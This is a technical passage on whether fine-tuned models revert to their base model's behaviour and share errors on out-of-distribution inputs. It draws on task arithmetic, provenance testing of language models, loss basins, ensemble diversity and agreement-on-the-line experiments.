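A direct test of reversion compares a fine-tuned model with its own starting point on inputs from outside the fine-tuning task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran this test on CLIP. They updated all the weights of the image encoder for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and froze the head at its zero-shot weights, so each model started with the same outputs as zero-shot CLIP. They trained a separate model for each of eight tasks, including recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and the contents of satellite images.

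In task arithmetic, a "task vector" is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights. Adding several task vectors to the base model can produce one model that does several tasks. For this to work perfectly, adding one task's vector must leave the outputs on every other task's inputs unchanged, which means complete reversion on those inputs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from it with a quantity called disentanglement error. For two tasks with vectors τ₁ and τ₂, scaled by α₁ and α₂, it is the sum of two rates:

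- the share of task 1's images on which the models θ₀ + α₁τ₁ and θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ give different predictions;
- the share of task 2's images on which θ₀ + α₂τ₂ and θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ give different predictions.

When α₂ is zero, the models compared on task 1's images are identical, so the error is just the share of task 2's images on which a model fine-tuned on task 1 disagrees with the base model.

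On 2,048 test images per dataset, the estimated error was very low in a small region around the base model and grew once both scaling factors exceeded 1, the value that corresponds to ordinary fine-tuning. The best scaling factor for task arithmetic was usually below 1. Outputs on other tasks therefore stay nearly the same near the base model and start to change as the weights move away, as we would expect from the first-order argument.

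Adding task vectors together shows how much they interfere in practice. If each vector changed nothing outside its own task, adding them all at full strength would keep 100% of the accuracy that separately fine-tuned models reach on their own tasks. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight vectors to the smallest CLIP model, with a common scaling factor, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. The combined model kept 76.5% of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the largest CLIP model.

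A change in the weights can halve accuracy on one task and barely affect it on another. In the smallest model, subtracting a vector cut average accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%. The ImageNet loss was small partly because the scaling factor was chosen to keep at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the individual predictions stayed the same.

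The first-order approximation does not fully describe how CLIP fine-tunes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning and applied them to a linearised CLIP, which keeps only the first-order terms. Accuracy on the individual tasks dropped significantly. With all eight sets of weight changes added together, the smallest model reached 57.1% when linearised and 71.4% in its ordinary form. The gap was smaller in the largest model (75.2% linearised and 85.1% ordinary), perhaps because each weight has to move less when there are more of them.

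They also fine-tuned the linearised model, so that the first-order formula held exactly. When they added the vectors, the smallest model kept 85.4% of the accuracy it had reached when fine-tuned on each task separately. This was better than 76.5%, but some interference remained. Linearity alone isn't enough for reversion, since the gradients of different tasks also have to be close to orthogonal.

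Pretraining seems to help confine the effects of fine-tuning to inputs like the fine-tuning data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined the neural tangent kernel of a CLIP model on satellite images and on photographs of cars. The patterns that the kernel uses to fit the satellite task were much stronger on the satellite images than on the cars. This separation was poor in a randomly initialised network, and task arithmetic, which adds together the weight changes from separate tasks, also failed there. The smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy when trained from random weights on each of eight tasks separately, but only 5.5% when the eight weight changes were combined, about the same as before any training. The kind of pretraining matters too. With the weight changes combined, a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels kept 52.2% of the accuracy it had reached on the tasks separately, while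 a CLIP model of the same design kept 80.0%.

These results support reversion on inputs largely unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Satellite images differ from cars much more than ships in fog differ from ships in sunshine, so a CIFAR10 classifier may revert much less on CIFAR10-C. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically lowers a model's zero-shot accuracy on other tasks, so reversion is incomplete even when the tasks are distant.

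### Language models and their parents

Some methods for language models assume reversion on unrelated prompts. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) describes a way to copy what a model learned in fine-tuning into another model. It picks out relevant prompts by looking for large changes from the base model, on the assumption that the output distribution shifts little on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

The best evidence on this assumption comes from provenance testing, which tries to determine whether one model was derived from another, often to enforce a licence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses two benchmarks of popular models from Hugging Face. One has 10 pretrained models and 100 derived models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. The other has 57 pretrained models and 383 derived models, all with under a billion parameters.

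They gave the models short random prompts, excluding any with an obvious continuation, and compared only each model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word). A candidate counted as a parent only if it agreed with the derived model significantly more often than every other pretrained model did. Random prompts are unlike almost any fine-tuning data, so this comes close to testing whether models revert to pretrained behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

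With 3,000 prompts, fine-tuned models agreed more with their true parent than with any other pretrained model in 93% of cases on the first benchmark and 89% on the second. The test identified 80 to 90% of the true parents, and 90 to 95% of its identifications were correct. Fine-tuned models evidently keep some of their parent's behaviour even on meaningless input.

But a ranking doesn't show how much of the parent's behaviour remains. If a derived model matched its parent on 30% of prompts and no other model on more than 20%, the test could easily identify the parent, even though the derived model would have changed its answer on most prompts. Nikolić and colleagues decline to treat any fixed level of agreement as proof of descent, because agreement depends on the task and on how heavily the model was fine-tuned. They also expect their test to miss parents after heavy fine-tuning on large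 and varied data.

High agreement doesn't prove descent either. In the second benchmark, the most similar pair of pretrained models gave the same token on 64% of random prompts. When Nikolić and colleagues chose prompts on which the models tend to disagree, that pair matched on only 16%. Raw agreement therefore depends heavily on the prompts, just as joint failure depends on how hard the inputs are. Since a random prompt has no correct continuation, none of these figures measures shared errors.

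More recent tests gave similar results. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, measured how a model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D change when a question is reworded. They compared the direction of these changes between models and identified the documented parent in all 22 cases. The parent always scored higher than models from other families, but a true parent pair scored higher than a pair from the same family only about 90% of the time. *Stemma* (2026) sorts outputs into a small set of decisions to remove differences in wording. Derived models kept more of the source model's pattern of decisions than unrelated models did.

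Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, come closer to measuring how much remains. They put 250 fixed general-knowledge questions to 32 models and recorded which tokens each model's late layers favoured. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens both favoured by the number that at least one favoured. This overlap was 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. When a model's weights were stored at a lower precision of 8 bits each, its overlap with the original was 0.92. Models fine-tuned from the same base were therefore clearly more alike than unrelated models, but far from interchangeable.

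Independently trained models that had seen identical data overlapped even more, at 0.48. Part of that overlap came from their vocabularies. After Wu and colleagues corrected for this, the overlap was 0.35 for models trained on identical data and 0.33 for models with a shared base. Training on the same data can apparently make two models about as similar as sharing a base does. However, general-knowledge questions may not be OOD for all these models, and models whose favoured tokens overlap can still give different final answers.

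Other researchers implant a distinctive behaviour in a model, known as a fingerprint, and check whether it survives later fine-tuning. This is a cleaner test of the first-order argument, since the later data are unrelated to the fingerprint. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tests fingerprinted models after three epochs of fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. Nearly all the fingerprints survived in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly fewer survived in a model with half a billion. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the fingerprint is a code spread over many responses. Almost every bit of the code survived fine-tuning on three instruction datasets, although individual responses could change. Both methods are designed to make fingerprints last, so ordinary behaviour may be less durable.

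Traces of the starting point can also remain after training that changes a model greatly. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the researchers pretrained a model on web text and then continued training it on children's stories or computer code. Their method could still distinguish the resulting models from ones that had the same later training but a different base. A model trained only to write code would presumably answer many prompts differently from its base, so a detectable trace is weak evidence that a model falls back on its base's behaviour.

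Fine-tuning leaves traces too. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA adaptations of the same base model could be distinguished by the text they generated. Changing the style and vocabulary of the text made this harder, but a substantial signal remained. No method could have distinguished the adapted models if they had all reverted completely to their base on the test prompts.

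## Does closeness in weight space mean similar errors?

Models fine-tuned from one base usually end up much closer together in weight space than models trained from scratch. It is less clear whether this closeness makes them fail on the same inputs, because the distance between two models' weights does not determine how similar their predictions are.

### Basins and the line between two models

Every setting of a network's weights has a loss, the number that training tries to lower. Researchers picture the loss as height in a landscape with one dimension per weight, and they call a low-lying region a basin. To test whether two trained models share a basin, they mix the models' weights in varying proportions,

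mixed weights = (1 − λ) × weights of model 1 + λ × weights of model 2

and measure the loss or accuracy as λ goes from 0 to 1. If performance holds up along the whole line, the models are in the same basin. If it collapses partway, there is a barrier between them. The line has to be straight because curved low-loss paths seem to connect almost any two trained networks.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this test on ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on separate datasets of photographs, clip art and quick sketches of everyday objects. They also trained the same network from random weights on each dataset. Pairs of fine-tuned models had no barrier between them, and some mixtures were slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers,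 even when both runs started from the same random weights. Sharing a starting point therefore kept two models in one basin only when that starting point was pretrained.

These runs lasted 100 epochs on the object datasets and 200 on the X-rays, much longer than light fine-tuning, so lightly fine-tuned models should be even less likely to leave the pretraining basin.

Neyshabur and colleagues also define a basin formally. A convex region of weight space (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets two conditions. The loss inside the region must differ from the region's average loss by at most ε on average, and moving about δ beyond the region's edge must raise the expected loss by at least 2ε. Using test error as the loss, they found that two models fine-tuned on photographs lay in a basin with an average error of 21.1% and an ε of 0.38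 percentage points.

Models in the same basin can still have learned different things. When Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between the weights of two models fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, accuracy rose in the middle. They concluded that models trained on photographs, clip art and sketches all share one basin. Yet a model trained on sketches presumably makes many mistakes on photographs that a model trained on photographs does not.

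A barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently either. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. The weights into the two units are 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes these weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still |x|. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0 and the output is 0 for every x, so the straight line between them crosses a barrier even though their predictions are identical. Some researchers suspect that large networks trained separately would mostly fall into one basin if their units were reordered to match.

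### Do closer models share more mistakes?

Neyshabur and colleagues measured the distance between models as the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights:

| Training data | Two fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned model and base | Two models from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 195 | 777 |
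| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

On the three object datasets, fine-tuned models were slightly further from each other than from the base. The clip-art models were 178 apart. They would have been about 222 apart if they had moved away from the base in unrelated directions, so they moved partly in the same direction. Their movements have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction.

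The paper reports that pairs of fine-tuned models make similar mistakes, because there are fewer images that only one of the two gets wrong. On clip art, there were 1,203 such test images for the fine-tuned pair, compared with 1,631 for the pair trained from random weights. But the fine-tuned models were also more accurate (74% against 58%), which by itself lowers this count.

The published counts of shared errors allow a fairer comparison. The two fine-tuned models were both wrong on the same 3,165 images, about 84% of each one's errors. The two models trained from random weights were both wrong on the same 5,359, about 87% of each one's errors. The accuracies imply a test set of roughly 14,600 images. Using that size, the error correlation is 0.78 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the pair trained from random weights, even though the second pair was 4.6 times as far apart in weight space.

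Even a fine-tuned model and one trained from random weights shared many errors. Their error correlation was 0.52, about three quarters of the maximum possible given their unequal accuracies (about 0.69).

The chest X-rays give some support to the opposite view. For all five conditions, the fine-tuned pair's errors had a higher Jaccard overlap, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Accuracy can't easily explain this, because the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. But the distances also differed least on this dataset, at 200 and 255. If distance controlled shared errors, the gap in overlap should have been larger on clip art. These comparisons use single pairs and in-distribution data, so they can't settle the question for OOD inputs.

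Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked at OOD inputs, but only with networks trained from scratch. They compared models by the cosine similarity of their weights and by the share of inputs on which their predictions differed. Networks that started from different random weights had nearly orthogonal weights after training (a cosine close to 0) and made quite different predictions. Versions saved during a single run had similar weights and made similar predictions. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses these results to explain why ensembles of separately trained networks work well.

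For one OOD test, Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and gave them photographs of house numbers. They measured how far the probabilities from five models diverged from the group's average:

| How the five models were made | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps away from one trained model | 0.155 |
| Versions saved during one run | 0.153 |
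| Samples from a five-direction model of late training | 0.087 |
| Samples that vary each weight separately | 0.034 |

Models built around a single run made more similar predictions on unfamiliar images than models from separate runs. The images were house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR10's classes, so the divergence measures how much predictions differ, not whether the models make the same errors.

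Distance in weight space doesn't fully explain which models make similar errors. Fort and colleagues report that models sampled around one run could lie relatively far from it and still make similar predictions. They also found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along a curved low-loss path between two separately trained networks, while the predictions changed substantially. A low loss therefore doesn't determine which inputs a model gets wrong.

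Another experiment separated the effect of the random starting weights from the effect of shuffling the data. Both made predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more, although the effect of shuffling grew with the learning rate. Fine-tuning from a single base removes the variation in starting weights except in the new head.

### Ensembles from one base and from several

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse an ensemble performs when its members are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model instead of different ones. Their ensembles average the members' predictions. They used five ResNet-50 models pretrained separately on ImageNet, and repeated the experiment with five pretrained without labels. A "local" ensemble has five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and a "global" ensemble has one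 fine-tuned from each of the five. Every model received a new, randomly initialised head, and fine-tuning updated all the weights.

The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SUN-397 (397 kinds of scene). The interpolation test showed no significant barriers within local ensembles. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy in percent. StarSSE is a method introduced in the same paper for getting more variety from one base.

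| Pretraining and task | Local | StarSSE | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, CIFAR10 | 97.52 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| With labels, SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.20 | 64.65 |
| Without labels, CIFAR10 | 97.97 | 98.06 | 98.14 |
| Without labels, CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 87.63 | 88.10 |
| Without labels, SUN-397 | 65.77 | 66.37 | 67.04 |

Global ensembles were more accurate in every comparison, by 0.17 to 2.42 points. Their individual members were no more accurate, so the gain came from greater diversity. Sadrtdinov and colleagues define diversity as the share of images on which two models' predictions differ, divided by the larger of their error rates and multiplied by 100.

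On CIFAR-100 with label-free pretraining, diversity was 66 for local ensembles and 80 for global ones. On CIFAR-100C, a corrupted version of the same test images, the figures were 63 and 76. Independent errors would give about 186 on the clean images and 158 on the corrupted ones, so even in global ensembles, whose models have separate bases, the errors were far from independent.

These figures also put a lower limit on shared failures. If two models have the same error rate and a diversity of D, the formula for agreement implies that

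share of each model's errors that the other also makes ≥ 1 − D/200

On the corrupted images, this share is at least 69% for models from one base and at least 62% for models from different bases. The true shares could be higher, because when two models give different wrong answers, both fail but their disagreement still counts as diversity. Sharing a base seems to increase the overlap, but much of it remains when the bases are pretrained separately on the same data.

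Corrupting the images did not make the local models fall back on a common set of answers either. Their diversity was 36% of the value expected from independent errors when the images were clean, and 40% when they were corrupted. The models had been fine-tuned for 25 epochs with different random heads, so this is weaker evidence about models that are fine-tuned very lightly or share a head.

### Exploring the basin and leaving it

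Sadrtdinov and colleagues then tried to get more diversity out of a single base. They began with snapshot ensembling, which fine-tunes a model, saves it, raises the learning rate, trains it again and saves the result, over and over. Each new member starts from the last one, so the later members drift further from the base. StarSSE changes the order:

1. Fine-tune one model from the base in the usual way.
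2. Start every other member from that fine-tuned model.
3. Train each of them separately, usually with a higher peak learning rate than in the first step, lowering the rate smoothly to the end.
4. Average the predictions of all the members, including the first.

Every later member is then one training run away from the first model. The first run can use settings that suit the task, and the later runs can use settings that produce more variety.

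For CIFAR-100 with label-free pretraining, StarSSE's best later runs used four times the usual learning rate and half the usual number of epochs. Diversity rose from 66 to 72, while the members' average accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.96% to 85.79%. This closed about 40% of the gap between the local and global ensembles. StarSSE closed about 80% of the gap on SUN-397 with labelled pretraining, but did worse than an ordinary local ensemble on CIFAR-10 with labelled pretraining.

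Snapshot ensembling can also push models out of the basin. With four times the usual learning rate and four times the epochs, diversity reached 81, about the same as for separately pretrained bases. But the models lost some of what pretraining had given them. Their average accuracy fell to 82.5%, and the ensemble's accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 87.3% for the ordinary local ensemble. Adding a penalty for moving away from the first fine-tuned model raised the ensemble's accuracy to 87.3%.

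More diversity did not help on corrupted images either. StarSSE's members were more diverse than ordinary local models (67 against 63), but the ensemble was less accurate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the individual members, which fell from 58.5% to 57.9%. Averaging the members' weights into a single model, which is possible only because they share a basin, worked better on these images than averaging their predictions.

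The experiment closest to light fine-tuning used CLIP on ImageNet, with ordinary models trained for 11 epochs at a learning rate of about 0.00001. StarSSE again beat the local ensemble on clean images. The experiment had no global ensemble for comparison because pretraining several CLIP models would have taken too much compute.

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, got diversity from pretraining instead, using 19 image tasks with only 1,000 training examples each. Ensembles fine-tuned from one base averaged 74.9% accuracy when the members differed only in data order and random image augmentation, and 75.6% when they also differed in settings such as the learning rate. Choosing from 15 bases pretrained from different random starts raised the average to 76.5%.

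They also built ensembles from "experts", models pretrained on one part of the data, such as a single branch of a label hierarchy. These averaged 76.4%, almost the same as the 15 separate bases, even though most experts were general models trained for two more epochs on one part of their pretraining data. Two models may therefore not need separate random starts to complement each other. However, part of the gain probably came from the method used to pick suitable experts for each task, rather than from diversity.

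Expert ensembles were slightly more accurate than single-base ensembles with varied settings on the ordinary ImageNet test images, and 2.2 points more accurate on average on altered versions of ImageNet. This fits the idea that a shared base limits an ensemble more on unfamiliar data. But Mustafa and colleagues did not measure how often the members failed together, and individual experts may also have been better on some of the altered images.

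### Different behaviour near the base

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that small random changes to a large language model's weights can change how it behaves, so closeness to the base does not force models to behave alike. Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, making 1,000 altered versions of each. The share of versions that beat the original on a given task grew with model size.

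The altered versions also had different strengths. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. Versions that did well on one task tended to do worse on others, and the rankings differed more between tasks as the models grew. (Noise in the test scores would also make the rankings differ, so this measure alone could overstate specialisation.)

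RandOpt tests thousands of altered versions of a model on some training examples, then combines the answers of the best ones by vote. Using the best 50 of 5,000 versions raised a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model's score on questions about images from 56.6% to 69.0%. On other tasks, voting among 50 versions did substantially better than using the single best one, which couldn't happen if all 50 gave the same answers.

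Part of this variety is superficial. RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems to 86.7%. Of the gain, 12.3 points came from correcting answers the base model had got wrong, and 19.0 came from putting answers that were already correct into the required format.

"Close" is also ambiguous here, because it can refer to the typical change in each weight or to the total distance moved. Noise of 0.005 per weight moves a model with half a billion weights a total distance of about 110, and one with 32 billion weights about 890. Fine-tuning also follows the gradients of its training examples rather than moving weights at random, so two fine-tuned models may never reach the different specialists that lie near their base.

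A much smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the effect of a given distance in weight space depends on pretraining. Gan and Isola took small networks for continuing one-dimensional curves and added the same amount of noise to the weights of each. In a network without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the altered networks continued a straight line in many different ways. After pretraining on straight lines alone, nearly all of them continued it correctly.

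### Different weights that predict alike

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, studied the opposite case by training 32 linear heads on one frozen image encoder, using five of CIFAR10's ten classes. The heads started from different random weights, but after 40 epochs they were almost parallel, with an average absolute cosine of 0.96, as expected if training lasted long enough to erase most of the initial differences.

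A penalty on similar weights lowered the average cosine between the heads to 0.02, making them nearly orthogonal, but their predictions changed much less. On familiar images, the variance between the heads' predicted probabilities was 0.00005. For separately trained networks it was 0.0221, about 440 times as much.

The weight penalty also barely improved how well the heads' disagreement identified unfamiliar images, which Gillis and colleagues scored from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The score rose from 0.646 to 0.656 for images from the five unused classes and fell from 0.697 to 0.685 for house numbers. With a stronger encoder, the penalty raised both scores by about 0.025. When the researchers instead gave each head a small extra layer and penalised similarity in that layer's activations, the variance on familiar images rose to 0.0093.

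The two trained heads of the ship classifier from the previous section are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.01. They still scored a clean ship almost identically, because clean images have almost no feature value in the second direction. They disagreed on a foggy ship, where that value was large, even though the distance between the heads was the same.

### The distance that matters

For two linear heads on one encoder, the relevant distance can be written exactly. Using feature directions that are uncorrelated on the inputs in question,

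average squared score difference = sum over directions of (average squared feature value) × (difference in head weight)²

The ship heads differ by 1.98 in the second direction. The average squared feature value in that direction is 0.001 on clean images, so the scores typically differ by about 0.06. If the average is 1 on foggy images, the scores typically differ by 1.98. This version of weight distance weights each direction by its average squared feature value on the inputs, whereas ordinary weight distance treats all directions equally.

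For full fine-tuning, the first-order argument gives a similar rule, with the gradient at each input in place of its features. Two models with very different weights can give nearly the same answer if the difference is almost orthogonal to that gradient, and even a small difference along the gradient can change the answer. The rule is only reliable near the base model's weights, so it doesn't apply to separately trained networks or the swapped units in the earlier example.

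This also explains why the rank of a LoRA correction doesn't determine how diverse an ensemble is. A rank-r correction to a layer depends on at most r directions in that layer's input, so the difference between two such corrections depends on at most 2r. In a layer with 12,288 inputs, two rank-2 corrections can differ along at most four directions, and both versions of the layer give the same output for any input with no component in those directions.

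A higher rank lets the models differ on more kinds of input, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Two high-rank corrections can be almost identical, and two rank-1 corrections can be large and change the output in opposite ways. Raising the rank without changing α also reduces α/r, the multiplier that scales the correction.

Even the right distance measures how much two models' outputs differ, and models with different scores can still make the same mistake. If both score "airplane" above "ship" for an image of a ship in fog, both are wrong, however far apart their scores are. Weight distance therefore can't replace testing the models on the unfamiliar inputs. A developer with a sample of those inputs can compare the models' predictions, and with labels for some of them can count the shared errors.

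## Agreement experiments on a single base model

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned one base model many times and measured how often the resulting models gave the same answer on OOD data. If the models all fell back on the same pretrained behaviour, their agreement would stay high while their accuracy dropped. They looked for a source of randomness in fine-tuning that would prevent this, so that agreement would follow the same linear trend as accuracy. Giving each model a different randomly initialized head worked in most of their experiments, while shuffling the data or changing the sample usually didn't.

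### One source of randomness at a time

Two fine-tuning runs normally differ in several ways at once. Saxena and colleagues built three kinds of ensemble, each with a single source of randomness:

- In a random-head ensemble, every model starts with a different random head.
- In a data-order ensemble, the models train on the same examples in different orders.
- In a data-subset ensemble, each model trains on its own random 10% of the examples. Some further runs used 30% or 50%.

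They also varied training length within every ensemble, because fitting a line requires models with a range of accuracies. All three kinds of ensemble contain this variation, so it can't explain a difference between them. A data-subset model sees fewer examples than the others, so they also trained random-head and data-order ensembles on smaller amounts of data.

For images, the base model was the ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP, and most of the runs were linear probes. The OOD data included corrupted photographs, new photographs collected to imitate an old test set, satellite images from other years and places, and pictures of household objects in other styles.

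The language experiments used 450 fully fine-tuned models, mainly from GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, which have roughly 350 million and 125 million parameters. One task was SQuAD, in which the model marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. The OOD versions take their passages from sources such as Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The other was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its main OOD test was SNLI, a similar dataset from a different source.

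An answer in SQuAD can be partly right, so Saxena and colleagues scored it with F1, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer. They measured agreement by computing the F1 between two models' answers.

### Random heads and the diagonal

For the linear probes on CLIP, OOD accuracy followed a line on most of the image datasets, and so did agreement in all three kinds of ensemble. But the agreement line matched the accuracy line only in the random-head ensembles. In the data-order and data-subset ensembles, the agreement line was much closer to the diagonal, where two models agree as often on OOD data as on ID data.

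Saxena and colleagues measure the consequences for ALine's accuracy estimates using mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true accuracy. On CIFAR10-C, the average error was 14.64% for random heads, 37.01% for data order and 35.85% for data subsets. At a true accuracy of 60%, these would be errors of about 9, 22 and 22 percentage points.

Four of the 19 corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise, speckle noise and glass blur) account for about 70% of the 14.64% error. On these four, even the random-head ensembles had no good agreement line, and the errors ranged from 37% to 66%. The average error on the other 15 was 5.44%.

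The household objects gave a similar result. Saxena and colleagues trained probes on one style of picture at a time (art, clip art, product photographs or ordinary photographs) and tested them on the other three. The average error was between 10% and 14% for random heads and between 21% and 110% for data order. For data subsets it was between 78% and 121% on three of the styles. For ordinary photographs the paper prints 3,078%, which may be a misprint for 30.78%. Estimated accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an average error of 3,078% would require at least one model to be less than about 3% accurate.

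Errors in accuracy estimates don't directly show how many mistakes two models share, but agreement near the diagonal puts a limit on it. Take the earlier pair of models, which were 95% accurate on ID data and 70% accurate on OOD data and agreed on 94% of ID inputs. If they were exactly on the diagonal, they would also agree on 94% of OOD inputs, and the formula for agreement would become

0.94 = 0.4 + (1 + s)J

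Since s can't exceed 1, the joint failure rate J must be at least 27%. Each model is wrong on 30% of the inputs, so the pair would share at least 90% of each model's errors. A pair on the accuracy line would agree on about 67% of OOD inputs and could share from 45% to 89% of its errors. If the errors were independent, the share would be 30%.

The data-order and data-subset ensembles were close to the diagonal but not exactly on it, so the 90% is only an illustration. But when agreement stays high and accuracy drops a lot, the models must be making many of the same mistakes. The worry about shared mistakes was therefore justified for linear probes that start from the same head. The random-head result is weaker evidence against shared mistakes, because models on the accuracy line can still share most of them.

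### A warning sign that stops working

Checking whether agreement follows a straight line doesn't catch this problem, even though developers without OOD labels are meant to use that check to decide whether to trust ALine. Saxena and colleagues repeated the CLIP experiment at several learning rates and batch sizes (the number of images used for each update), testing on pixelated images. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 100, the line explained 99.2% of the variation in agreement for random heads, 98.0% for data order and 97.8% for data subsets. Two of these three lines have the wrong slope, but all three would pass the 95% threshold that the researchers use elsewhere to discard unreliable datasets.

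A developer who has only shuffled the data would therefore see a clean line near the diagonal, as they would if the shift were harmless. To tell the two cases apart, they have to know how the models were made or label some of the OOD data.

### Why the head might matter

We would expect the random-head result if each model keeps its initial head weights along feature directions that training hardly affects. Saxena and colleagues also trained random-head probes on only ten CIFAR10 images per class, which should leave many directions of the head untrained. Agreement again followed the accuracy line, which fits this explanation.

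Earlier work on networks trained from scratch ranked the sources of randomness differently. On ID data, models trained on different subsets disagreed the most, and those with different initial weights agreed slightly more often. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because they compare OOD agreement with ID agreement, instead of looking at ID agreement alone, and because their models had much less training.

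To check the role of training, they built the same ensembles from ResNet18, the small network they trained from scratch on CIFAR10 for up to 200 epochs. All three kinds showed agreement-on-the-line on images with artificial snow, which supports the idea that heavy training makes the source of randomness less important. But the ResNet18 also had a different architecture from the CLIP probes, was not pretrained, and had all its weights trained. A cleaner control would fine-tune the same pretrained model for progressively longer until the data-order ensembles reached the accuracy line.

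The experiments also varied which weights were trained. On GPT2, they compared LoRA with two other methods that train few weights: IA3, which learns multipliers for some of the model's internal activations, and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. With SQuAD as the ID data and Reddit passages as the OOD data, all three methods gave the same result as full fine-tuning. Models with different random heads showed agreement-on-the-line, while models trained with different data orders or on different data subsets didn't. The number of trained weights therefore doesn't seem to determine whether agreement-on-the-line appears, although this comparison used only one base model and one distribution shift.

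### Where the gap narrows or disappears

The advantage of random heads varies widely between experiments. The table gives the average percentage error of the accuracy estimates (F1 estimates for SQuAD).

| Base model and training | OOD data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probing | CIFAR10-C | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | CIFAR10-C | 29.37 | 69.98 | 33.57 |
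| GPT2-Medium, full fine-tuning | SQuAD, Amazon | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| GPT2-Medium, full fine-tuning | SQuAD, Reddit | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| OPT-125M, full fine-tuning | SQuAD, Reddit | 5.43 | 8.70 | 9.65 |
| BERT, full fine-tuning | SQuAD, Reddit | 8.62 | 9.16 | 18.64 |
| OPT-125M, full fine-tuning | SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |
| OPT-125M, linear probing | SNLI | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT2-Medium, linear probing | SNLI | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
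| GPT2, writing out the answer | SQuAD, Reddit | 6.60 | 6.57 | 10.08 |

Random heads were best in eight of the ten rows, but sometimes only slightly. For BERT on Reddit passages, they beat data order by about half a percentage point. For fully fine-tuned CLIP, they beat data subsets by about four points, but their 29.37% error is still too large for the estimates to be very useful. For linear probes on GPT2-Medium, data subsets did slightly better than random heads.

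It is hard to know which of the small gaps are real. In the published paper's checklist, Saxena and colleagues answer "yes" to a question about error bars, but the tables they cite give average errors, which don't show how much the result would change if someone trained the same kind of ensemble again. The gap between 5.3% and 6.7% could easily be noise, but the gap between 14.64% and 37.01% on CIFAR10-C probably isn't.

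The last row is the most relevant to modern language models, which usually write their answers and so don't need a new head. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2 with LoRA to write out the answer to each SQuAD question. Instead of randomising a head, they randomised the starting values of one LoRA matrix. The other matrix starts at zero, so every model in all three ensembles began with exactly the base model's outputs. If light fine-tuning left those outputs mostly unchanged on OOD passages, the models should have agreed too often for agreement-on-the-line to hold, but it held in all three ensembles.

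Their explanation is that a model choosing among all possible tokens can differ from another model in many more ways than a model marking words in a passage can. That may be right, but the training also differed. The writing models trained for at most 4 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the models that marked words trained for up to 20 epochs at much lower rates. LoRA can't be the reason, because GPT2 models that used LoRA and marked words still needed random heads.

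### How light was the fine-tuning?

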